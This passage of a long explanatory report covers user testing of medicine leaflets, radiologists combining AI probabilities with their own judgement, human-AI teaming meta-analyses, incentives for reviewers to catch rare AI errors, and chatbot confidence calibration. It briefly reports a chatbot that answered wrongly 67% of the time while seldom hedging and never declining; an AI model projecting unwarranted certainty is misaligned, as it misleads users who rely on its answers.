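Not every leaflet has to be tested. A company can instead argue that its leaflet is similar enough to one that has already passed, an approach regulators call bridging. Norway has also not required tests of leaflets it approved before the rule existed, unless the product changes in an important way.

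### What testing revealed

In 1997 the European Commission proposed a model leaflet and a method for testing leaflets on consumers. Researchers gave a leaflet based on the model to 20 people, and a version redesigned using principles of good information design to a matched group of 20. Each person had to find and understand 15 pieces of information, and the target for each piece was 16 correct answers out of 20. The leaflet based on the model met the target on three of the 15, and the redesigned version on eight. Readers of the first leaflet also misunderstood key ideas about who should not take the medicine and how it interacts with other medicines. Both versions would fail today, because every item has to meet the target.

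Raynor and Bryant (2013), in *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public*, applied the method to a document that the law does not require anyone to test. When the European Medicines Agency approves a medicine, it publishes a summary explaining the decision to the public. A patient reviews each summary for plain language first. Raynor and Bryant chose the summary for Bondronat, a medicine for high blood calcium and for breast cancer that has spread to the bone. They tested 19 points on four groups of ten people:

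| Version | Points that met the target |
|---|---|
| Original, on paper | 6 of 19 |
| Rewritten, on paper | 14 of 19 |
| Original, on screen | 6 of 19 |
| Rewritten, on screen | 16 of 19 |

In both original versions, all ten readers found the passage on what the tablets can do to the food pipe, but none understood it. After the rewrite, all ten understood it in both formats. Yet most readers of the original paper version had said they had no problem with the language, so asking people whether a text is clear is less reliable than testing whether they understand it.

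The rewrite did not improve everything. Nine out of ten readers of each original version understood how the medicine prevents fractures, compared with seven out of ten for the new paper version and six for the new screen version. Simpler wording can also be less precise. The original described one side effect as "seen in between 1 and 10 patients in a hundred", while the new version described it as "less than 1 in 10", which would also be true of a one-in-a-million risk.

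Raynor co-founded the company that ran the interviews and Bryant managed it, so both had an interest in showing that user testing works. But they published the scores for every question, including those that got worse.

### What 16 out of 20 can show

Suppose that a share *p* of all potential readers would find and understand a given item. The chance that at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen readers do so is the sum, for *k* = 16 to 20, of:

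[20! ÷ (*k*! × (20 − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*)

If *p* is 70%, the chances of exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 correct answers are 13.0%, 7.2%, 2.8%, 0.7% and 0.1%, which add up to about 24%. The table gives the total for other values of *p*, and for a test five times as large with the same 80% pass mark.

| Share of readers who would understand the item | Chance of passing with 16 of 20 | Chance of passing with 80 of 100 |
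|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | Below 0.1% |
| 70% | 24% | 2% |
| 80% | 63% | 56% |
| 90% | 96% | Above 99% |

A pass is good evidence that more than 60% of readers understand the item, but it cannot rule out that only 70% do. A score of exactly 16 out of 20 is statistically compatible with anywhere from about 56% to 94% of readers understanding it.

Passing a whole leaflet is harder. If 90% of readers understand each of 15 items, all 15 pass only about 52% of the time, compared with about 96% of the time if 95% of readers understand each item. These figures assume that the results are independent, which is not fully true because the same 20 people answer every question. Even so, the rule gives companies a reason to aim well above 81%.

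Repeated testing, however, makes an item more likely to pass. An item that only 70% of readers understand has a 56% chance of passing at least once in three tests, even if the company's rewording doesn't improve it. And if a company rewrites the leaflet after the first ten interviews, its 20 participants have not all read the same text.

Raynor and Bryant's results suggest that a test on ten people can be unreliable. The original summary passed the test on six points on paper and six on screen, but only three points passed in both formats. Three of the ten people who read it on paper understood how many patients on an infusion got a fever, compared with nine of the ten who read it on screen. The format may explain part of the difference, but chance probably does too.

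The two-part target can also produce odd results. Eight of ten people understood who cannot take the tablets, both before and after the rewrite on paper. Before the rewrite, nine people found the passage, and eight out of nine was close enough to 90% to pass. After it, all ten found the passage, so the score fell to eight out of ten, which was too low to pass.

A pass mark can also exaggerate differences. The Commission's model leaflet passed on three items and its rival on eight. If all the items were equally hard, these results would be expected when about 69% of readers understand each item in the model leaflet and 78% in its rival. The shares of correct answers would be more informative than the number of passes.

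Small tests are much better at finding faults than at showing that none are left. If a sentence confuses 30% of readers, a test with ten participants has a 97% chance of including at least one person it confuses. Several small rounds with revisions in between are therefore a sensible way to improve a leaflet. A regulator who wants to know how many patients will understand the final version needs a larger test of that version.

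The right pass mark also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Regulators apply the same 81% pass mark to every question in the test, whether it concerns a forgotten dose or a reaction that could kill. Under the cost-loss rule, a misunderstanding that could lead to a fatal overdose justifies a higher mark, and a bigger test to check whether the leaflet meets it.

### A template that nobody had tested

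Companies cannot freely redesign a leaflet that does badly in testing. A committee of the European Medicines Agency sets a template with a fixed sequence of headings and some required wording. The law prescribes only the order of the information, but regulators generally enforce the rest of the template too. Pander Maat, Lentz and Raynor pointed out in 2015 that nobody had tested the template itself, although companies had to test every leaflet they wrote with it.

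In *How to Test Mandatory Text Templates*, Pander Maat, Lentz and Raynor (2015) faced the difficulty that a template has no text to understand. They made two kinds of document from each of two templates, the official one and their own alternative. One kind had real headings over meaningless text, and the other was a complete leaflet for an existing epilepsy medicine under an invented name. They asked 64 British and 64 Dutch people where in the document they would expect to find the answers to practical questions.

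People found information more easily with the alternative template, especially in the complete leaflet, and clearly preferred it. The template had more subheadings, such as "How much to take" and "When to take", and put the directions for use before the warnings. But some changes backfired, including a new heading about checking with a doctor, and some headings worked better in one language than in the other. Pander Maat and colleagues conclude that each translation of a template needs its own test. Their experiment measured only whether people could find information, so it does not show that the alternative template improved understanding.

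An AI developer's task would be closer to testing a template than testing a leaflet, because a flood-alert system produces a new message for each storm, while a leaflet has the same text for every reader. Makers of medical software already run usability tests, and the developer of the flood alerts could similarly test their format and a sample of messages. An interviewer could show 20 warehouse managers an alert that gives a 30% chance of flooding, tell them what barriers and a flood would cost, and ask what they would do. The results would hold only for messages like those in the sample.

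### Reading and acting outside the test

User testing shows what people understand when an interviewer asks them to read a leaflet and answer questions about it, but patients at home may not open it. The British medicines regulator commissioned *Research on the Role of Patient Information Leaflets* (Humphreys and Gill, 2026), which drew on discussions with 128 people and a survey of more than 2,000 adults to examine how people in the UK use leaflets.

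Of those surveyed, 53% said they would use the leaflet to find out how to safely and effectively take a medicine prescribed by a GP or dentist, but only 5% would rely on it alone. Most would also ask someone or read the label, and 6% would use an AI tool such as ChatGPT. For a new medicine, 69% said they would read in detail the section on how to take it. If 81% of those readers understood a given instruction, only 56% of all patients would learn it from the leaflet. People's predictions of their own behaviour may also be optimistic.

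Only 1% of respondents gave distrust as a reason for not reading leaflets, and people in the discussion groups generally thought that leaflets were accurate and comprehensive. They complained about small print, length and poor design, and many wanted a summary of the key facts at the top. Some said that long lists of very rare side effects made it hard to judge the risks. A leaflet can pass on each of the test's 15 questions and still put off someone who isn't being interviewed about it.

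The discussion groups also showed that people on repeat prescriptions seldom or never look at the leaflet again. If a company adds a new warning, the patients who have taken the medicine longest may be the least likely to see it, however clearly the company writes it.

Even a reader who understands every word of a leaflet may be unable to act on it. Cutts (2015), in *Making leaflets clearer for patients*, examined leaflets from relatives' bathroom cabinets. One, for a blood pressure medicine, told patients to see a doctor if they noticed low levels of magnesium and sodium in their blood. Another, for paracetamol, told them to report a severe drop in white blood cells. A test participant could find and correctly explain either instruction, but no patient can notice these changes without a blood test. Cutts picked the leaflets informally, and some may have been too old to have required testing,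 so they do not show how common such instructions are.

The guideline asks participants to show that they could act appropriately, and the questions about imagined situations are meant to test this. They measure usability better than asking someone to explain a sentence, but a participant who says they would call a doctor has not had to do it. To find out whether a leaflet leads to better decisions, researchers would have to compare how patients act after reading different versions.

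### The 2026 reform

The European Parliament approved a reform of EU pharmaceutical law on 25 November 2026. The new directive enters into force on 23 December, and most of the reform applies from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines.

According to the February compromise text (Council of the European Union, 2026), the reform keeps the test. Leaflets must still reflect consultations with target patient groups and enable users to act appropriately. The articles on leaflets contain no pass mark, so the mark of 16 out of 20 remains guidance. The Commission could ask for larger tests without a new law.

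The bigger change is that companies will have to provide leaflets both on paper and electronically, although a country can choose to require only one. Where the leaflet is only electronic, patients can ask for a free printed copy. The articles do not specify whether the electronic version needs its own user test, but the Bondronat results are a reason to test it separately.

Electronic leaflets could make new warnings easier to notice, but will not by themselves make the text clearer. Three associations of drug manufacturers argued that work on leaflet content should continue alongside the move to electronic versions (AESGP, EFPIA and MfE, 2024). The British patients wanted a summary of how to take the medicine at the beginning of the leaflet. For antibiotics and similar medicines, the compromise text instead adds a section there that includes information on drug resistance.

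## Radiologists given accurate AI predictions

A leaflet test can show that readers understand an instruction without showing that it improves their decisions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, economists Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 professional radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, probabilities from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. On average, the radiologists' diagnoses did not improve.

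### The experiment

The cases were 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gives a probability for each of several conditions. The main analysis covers two of them: cloudy areas in the lungs ("airspace opacity") and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

Each radiologist worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and all three together. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. For each condition, the radiologist used a slider to give its probability and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

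Most participants saw each patient only once. One group diagnosed the same patients with each of the four sets of information, at least two weeks apart, and another diagnosed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. These two groups let the researchers compare the same person's assessment of the same X-ray with and without the AI's prediction.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to estimate the probability of each and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%. An "accurate" answer here is one that agrees with the panel, which could itself be wrong. The main results held when the researchers defined the standard in other ways, such as leaving out borderline cases. The panel had the clinical history, which if anything made the comparison harder for the AI.

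### Gains and losses that cancelled out

On a ranking measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's probability and the radiologist's own scored 0.88. The radiologists' probabilities therefore contained information that the AI's lacked, and an ideal user would have gained from using both.

When participants saw the AI's probabilities, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's, and they took about 4% longer per case. But the average distance between their probabilities and the panel's verdict did not change significantly. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced that distance by 4%.

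The average combines two opposite effects. When the AI's probability was close to zero, seeing it moved radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's. When the probability was mid-range, seeing it moved their assessments further from the panel's and led to more wrong decisions. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure without it and harmed those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

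Radiologists also differed individually, and only 48% of them improved on average. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, argues in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* for adapting AI assistance to the individual doctor. Experience and unaided accuracy do not reliably predict who benefits. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a better predictor in the same data. Radiologists who judged their own accuracy well gained more.

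### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

An ideal user would never be worse off on average for seeing an extra piece of evidence. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The rule is simplest here in terms of odds, so that a 60% chance is odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Their model is:

log(odds with AI) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds without AI)

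"Strength" is how many times more likely the AI's figure is when the condition is present than when it is absent. An ideal user has *b* = *d* = 1 and accounts for any overlap between the AI's evidence and their own.

In the version that best fits the data, *b* is 0.26 and *d* is 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. It cannot explain the harm, however, because adjusting an assessment too little in the right direction still improves it.

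The harm comes from the other error in the model, which is that the radiologists acted as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition, and that for one patient a radiologist puts the chance at 60% and the AI puts it at 30%. Since 30% is twice the base rate, a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will raise their estimate. Giving the AI's evidence full weight would raise it from 60% to 78%, and using the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated would raise it to 64%. But the AI arrived at a much lower figure from the same image, which is probably a reason to go below 60%.

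The researchers calculated that ignoring the overlap would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, showing the AI's probability did move radiologists' assessments further from the panel's verdict, by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance was 0.22.

The finding that the AI helped in some cases and harmed in others comes from randomised comparisons. The evidence for the two errors is less certain because it comes from a statistical model that the researchers had not registered in advance. The radiologists may also have reasoned sensibly from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked.

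The radiologists seem to have understood what the AI's figures meant. They had studied 50 examples and passed a comprehension test, and only two of the 104 who commented on the tool seemed confused by it. They could also examine each X-ray themselves. This was therefore not an oversight failure as defined in the first section. The output was accurate and interpretable, but on average it was not usable.

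### Giving each case to the doctor or the AI

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should decide each case, given how radiologists actually behaved. They weighed wrong decisions against the cost of a radiologist's time, about $10 per patient. For airspace opacity, the best policy left the clearest cases to the AI. Even when missed diagnoses were weighted very heavily, it involved radiologists in only 51% of cases, and in most of those they did better without seeing the AI's probability. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would have sent many more cases to a radiologist with AI help.

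In an editorial in the Radiological Society of North America's journal (RSNA, 2025), Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for a clear separation of roles. Separation solves the problem of combining evidence, but it means that no doctor looks at some patients' X-rays. Someone would still have to be responsible for those cases and arrange an independent check, such as having radiologists read a random sample of them. The experiment did not test such a safeguard.

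### Newer studies: more deference

CheXpert dates from 2019, and the participants had little time to get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large US health system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert with a heat map of the suspicious area. Radiologists rejected 30% of these alerts in the first year and 12% by the second.

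Radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped examining them closely. Patient mortality stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days that could help show whether the radiologist or the AI had been right.

Agreement rates cannot show how carefully people check. Radiologists who hovered over very few of the alerts agreed with 81% of the flags, and so did those who hovered over the most. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suspect that the first group's disagreements came from bypassing the AI and the second group's from examining its findings closely.

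Deferring to AI can lead radiologists to miss cancers they would otherwise find. In an experiment reported in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, radiologists read 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm. When the AI wrongly suggested no cancer, the typical radiologist found 39% of the cancers, compared with 71% without AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at the cancers. Nearly half of the AI's suggestions in this test were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the experiment shows how much harm a wrong suggestion does but can't tell us how often such harm occurs in practice.

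These findings seem to contradict those of Agarwal and colleagues, whose radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The format of the AI's output may explain part of the difference. A radiologist who sees a probability of 30% can tell that the AI's evidence is inconclusive, while a yes-or-no flag looks the same whether the case was clear or barely crossed the threshold. Time may matter too, since the rejection rate for lung clots fell only after months of use. A hospital that introduces such a tool should therefore expect radiologists to underuse it at first and watch for them deferring to it too much later.

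### Humans with AI across many tasks

Radiology is one of many fields in which researchers have compared people, AI and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. Their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 at each stage. The table gives the average differences in performance, measured in standard deviations.

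| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, so by the definition used here the outputs were usable on average. But the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The second figure for 2026 is not clearly worse than the one for 2024, because their margins of error overlap. The 2026 figure also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, since few experiments measured how the AI did alone.

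The 2024 analysis found that the result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same method for different tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
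| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell whether to trust the AI or themselves. If so, overseers will find it harder to add anything as AI improves.

Gaube and colleagues list three increasingly demanding aims for human oversight of AI: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and performing better together than either the human or the AI could alone. Most human-AI combinations in these experiments did not achieve the third. An overseer could still be useful for catching rare, disastrous errors, which hardly affect average accuracy.

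The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is consistent with the argument for dividing X-rays between radiologists and AI, although the studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Measuring usability by decisions

An average improvement does not show how much better people could have done. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal user who sees the same evidence and makes the best possible use of it. The same idea gives a simple measure of usability, which needs three scores:

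- what overseers achieve without the output
- what an ideal user of the output would achieve
- what overseers actually achieve with it

Suppose radiologists make the right decision in 70 of 100 cases without an AI and 74 with it, and an ideal user of the AI would make the right decision in 90. The radiologists have gained (74 − 70) ÷ (90 − 70), or a fifth, of what they could have. If some mistakes do more harm than others, the scores should be in money or another measure of harm.

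The ideal user in the example still gets ten cases wrong, because nothing in the evidence could have prevented those mistakes. The ideal user's score therefore does not require perfect foresight, unlike the top score on Palmer and Richardson's scale for weather forecasts.

Guo and colleagues set zero on their own scale at the score of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. If the AI in the example scored 80 by itself, a result of 74 would fall below zero, even though the radiologists had improved. A hospital deciding whether to involve a doctor at all needs this comparison, but one deciding whether to show doctors the AI's output needs to compare how they perform with and without it.

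A score of 74 also leaves open what went wrong. Suppose the AI alone also gets 70 cases right, and that it and the radiologist disagree on 40 of the 100. Each is right in 20 of the 40, and the evidence shows an ideal user which is which. They agree on the other 60 cases and are right in 50 of those. Four radiologists could all score 74 in different ways:

| Radiologist | Follows the AI when it is right (of 20) | Follows the AI when it is wrong (of 20) | Lost by relying too much or too little | Lost by choosing the wrong cases |
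|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 4 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Trusting | 20 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Undiscerning | 12 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Trusting and undiscerning | 16 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

The last radiologist's loss has two parts. This radiologist follows the AI in 28 of the 40 disagreements. Someone who followed it equally often but chose the best cases would follow it in all 20 where it was right and eight where it was wrong, which gives 50 + 20 + 12 = 82. The drop from 90 to 82 is the loss from relying on the AI too often, and the drop from 82 to 74 is the loss from following it in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

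Telling the sceptical and trusting radiologists how often the AI is right could help both, since they trust it too little and too much respectively. The undiscerning radiologist already follows it as often as they should, and instead needs to know which kinds of case it gets wrong.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance, and people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

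The ideal user's score is difficult to estimate. Because every X-ray is different, a statistical model can fit past cases too closely and overstate what anyone could have achieved. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower estimate, grouping similar cases to get the lower one. The method also requires people to decide without the AI first and someone to establish the right answers.

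Even so, it can reveal that people leave a lot of useful information unused. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed judgements by 5,524 people about whether videos were fake. On a scale where 100 is all the useful information available, people's unaided judgements contained about 15 and the AI's predictions about 65. After people saw those predictions, their judgements contained only about 30.

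### Do explanations help?

Developers often add explanations so that people can tell when to trust an AI. Guo and colleagues note that an explanation that software calculates from the case and the AI's answer adds no information to them. In theory, then, an ideal user gains nothing from it. It can only help real people notice something they would otherwise miss.

The broadest evidence that explanations do not help is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found no significant effect from either explanations or displays of the AI's confidence. They suggested that researchers pay less attention to both. In the law school experiment, explanations improved people's answers when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall.

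In the 2026 meta-analysis, by contrast, people improved more on their unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation. Generative AI can give explanations in ordinary language, which may be more helpful than the charts and heat maps of older systems. But the comparison was exploratory and made between studies, so something else about the studies with explanations could be responsible for the larger improvement.

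A chest X-ray experiment that RSNA reported shows that explanations can help and mislead. Some doctors saw "local" explanations, which highlight the part of the image that mattered most to the AI's answer. Others saw "global" explanations, which show similar images from earlier cases.

| AI advice | Doctors' accuracy with local explanations | Doctors' accuracy with global explanations |
|---|---|---|
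| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Doctors trusted the AI more quickly when it gave local explanations, whether or not it was right. If the AI were right 90% of the time, doctors would be about 86% accurate with local explanations and about 79% with the other kind, because they would accept more of its advice, not because they would be better at spotting its mistakes. The experiment compared two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show how accurate doctors would have been without any.

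AI may both help and harm less experienced doctors the most. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a breast-imaging study in which explanations helped less experienced doctors more than experienced ones. The article also warns that AI can make a mistake more persuasive, and recommends teaching doctors about this risk early in their careers.

The best case for explanations comes from the 2025 study, which had a different design. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI. The researchers disguised two features of each house, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, so that the AI could use them but people could not interpret them. An ordinary explanation showed how much each feature raised or lowered the AI's estimate. The new kind also highlighted the features that gave the AI information missing from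 people's own estimates.

The AI's help reduced the average error by 5.96 percentage points with no explanation, 5.88 with the ordinary explanation, and 6.94 with the new one. The new explanation's advantage was about one point, in a task the researchers had designed so that the AI would have something to add. Still, the highlights addressed the error that Agarwal and colleagues inferred in radiologists, because they separated what the AI added from what people already knew.

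An explanation that only justifies the AI's answer will mostly make people accept the answer more often, which is dangerous when they already accept its answers too readily. Developers should test explanations both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, and report the results separately.

### Paying people to stay vigilant

Even an overseer who can spot errors has to keep looking for them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises an argument by the business school's Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that motivating people to look for AI errors costs more as the errors become rarer.

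Suppose that checking a case takes effort worth 5 to the reviewer and catches every error. The employer cannot see the effort and pays only when the final result is right. A reviewer who checks is therefore always paid, and one who approves everything unread goes unpaid only when the AI is wrong. Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if the payment multiplied by the AI's error rate is more than 5. The last column assumes that each uncaught error costs the employer 20,000.

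| AI error rate | Payment needed per correct result | Average loss that checking prevents per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 20 |

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, checking would still prevent an average loss of 20 for effort worth 5, but no sensible employer would pay 5,000 per case to have it done. Bastani and Cachon expect some organisations to let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures. Others may delay adopting it, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

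The example assumes that reviewers care only about pay. Most radiologists also care about their patients and reputations, and a hospital could audit their work or add test cases with known errors. Still, Wharton warns that professional norms alone will not keep people attentive when an AI rarely fails.

Agarwal and colleagues also randomly offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this did not significantly change the effects of the AI. Apparently, those radiologists were already trying to be accurate and needed a better way to combine the AI's evidence with their own.

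Bastani and Cachon's argument also suggests that a cheaper solution is to make AI errors easier to predict. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1 case in 1,000, but all its errors fall in a recognisable 1% of cases. Within that group, it is wrong 1 time in 10. The reviewer can ignore the other 99%, and a payment of 50 for each case in the group is enough to make checking worthwhile.

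## Chatbots that state their confidence

The radiologists saw the AI's confidence as a number, but a chatbot user usually sees only sentences and has to judge from them how likely the answer is to be right. A pharmacist who uses a chatbot to look up a dose is responsible for what happens next. If the answer reads the same whether it has a 95% or 50% chance of being right, the pharmacist cannot tell how certain it is, so the output is not interpretable.

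### Token probabilities, stated numbers and wording

Researchers can look for a language model's confidence in three places. Suppose that a model answers a multiple-choice question with option B:

1. The model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next one. If "B" gets 60%, that is the model's confidence in B.
2. Someone can ask the model how confident it is. It may reply "95%", and nothing forces this number to match the 60%.
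3. The wording of the answer also conveys confidence. "The answer is B, because..." sounds certain, and "It might be B" does not.

Open questions have no lettered options, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. So researchers may show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "true" as a measure of its confidence. They may also ask the question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree.

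Most users see only the wording of a chatbot's answer. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's stated confidence, in words or numbers, may reflect a learned style of communication rather than the model's knowledge. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a Columbia Journalism Review test that gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in 7.5% of its answers, and never declined to answer.

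Studies disagree about whether a chatbot's token probabilities or the confidence numbers it states better predict correctness. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which is better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' token probabilities with the confidence people inferred from the models' wording. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 to answer multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini to give short answers to trivia questions. Newer models have replaced all three.

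The 301 participants, all US residents, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations. They estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own estimates. For the multiple-choice questions, they then chose an answer themselves.

The researchers scored both the models' confidence and the users' confidence on calibration error and discrimination. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. If users are 90% confident in each of 20 answers and 14 (70%) are right, the error for that group is 20 points, or 0.20. The overall score is the average across groups, weighted by group size. To measure discrimination, they calculated the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than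 guessing.

| | Model's own confidence | Users, default explanations | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| **Discrimination (higher is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

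Steyvers and colleagues call the differences between the first two columns the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. On the multiple-choice questions, the calibration gap arose mainly because users overestimated how often the models were right.

The choice of questions may have widened the calibration gap. The researchers selected questions across the whole range of model confidence, so users saw far more low-confidence answers than they normally would. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they came from. A user who expected its usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. That expectation cannot explain the discrimination gap, which depends only on how users ranked the answers. The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but users reading the explanations could barely do so.

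#### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, responses began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some were long (typically 64 to 115 words), some were short (24 to 34), and some gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. Users were more confident when the wording was more confident, as they should be, but also when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

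The researchers then used their existing ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the token probabilities. They kept only the ratings where a participant had happened to see "not sure" with a low probability, "somewhat sure" with a middling one or "sure" with a high one. Both gaps narrowed, as the last column of the table shows. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement because the researchers chose the probability cut-offs that worked best. For GPT-3.5, though, users still did better than with default explanations when the researchers averaged the results over all the cut-offs they tried.

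Telling a model to sound unsure can also make its answer worse. When asked to explain briefly why it was not sure of a correct physics answer, GPT-3.5 ended its explanation by endorsing a wrong one.

Matched wording did not improve the answers that users chose. In the two experiments with GPT-3.5, users got 51% right on average, about the same as the model (52%). Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Few users had the specialist knowledge to correct the model, and they could not leave a question blank. A pharmacist who learns that an answer is doubtful can check a reference book, so matched wording would probably be more useful in practice than it was in these experiments.

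### Why a calibrated model can leave its users badly informed

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. Its token probabilities give 50 of the answers a 90% chance of being right, and 45 of them are. They give the other 50 answers a 50% chance, and 25 are right, so the model is perfectly calibrated.

Checking an answer costs the user 2 and catches any mistake. Acting on a wrong answer costs 10. By the cost-loss rule, an answer is worth checking if its chance of being wrong is above 20%. Three users read the same answers:

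| Chance of being right, according to the user | User's calibration error | Answers checked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 50%, the same as the model | 0 | The 50 doubtful ones | 50 × 2 + 5 × 10 = 150 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | All 100 | 100 × 2 = 200 |
| 85% for every answer | 0.15 | None | 30 × 10 = 300 |

The model's calibration error is zero in every row, but the last user loses twice as much as the first. Many of the participants who read default explanations resemble the last user, because all the answers sound about equally convincing and better than they are. The user who says 70% every time is right on average but, like the flat flood forecast, does not distinguish one case from another.

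Testing the model alone would not show whether users are well informed. A developer has to ask users how likely they think each answer is to be right, then measure both their calibration and their discrimination.

### What a stated percentage measures

An obvious remedy is to have the chatbot state its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the confidence ratings that 15 models gave on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, and two models scored better than the human tester. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, give more nuanced confidence estimates.

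Stated confidence can be much less reliable on an unusual task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence varied widely between models, so the stated level depended mostly on which model had answered.

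*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examined what a model's stated confidence predicts. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and had to choose between showing it to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know". The first-stage prompts did not mention this choice.

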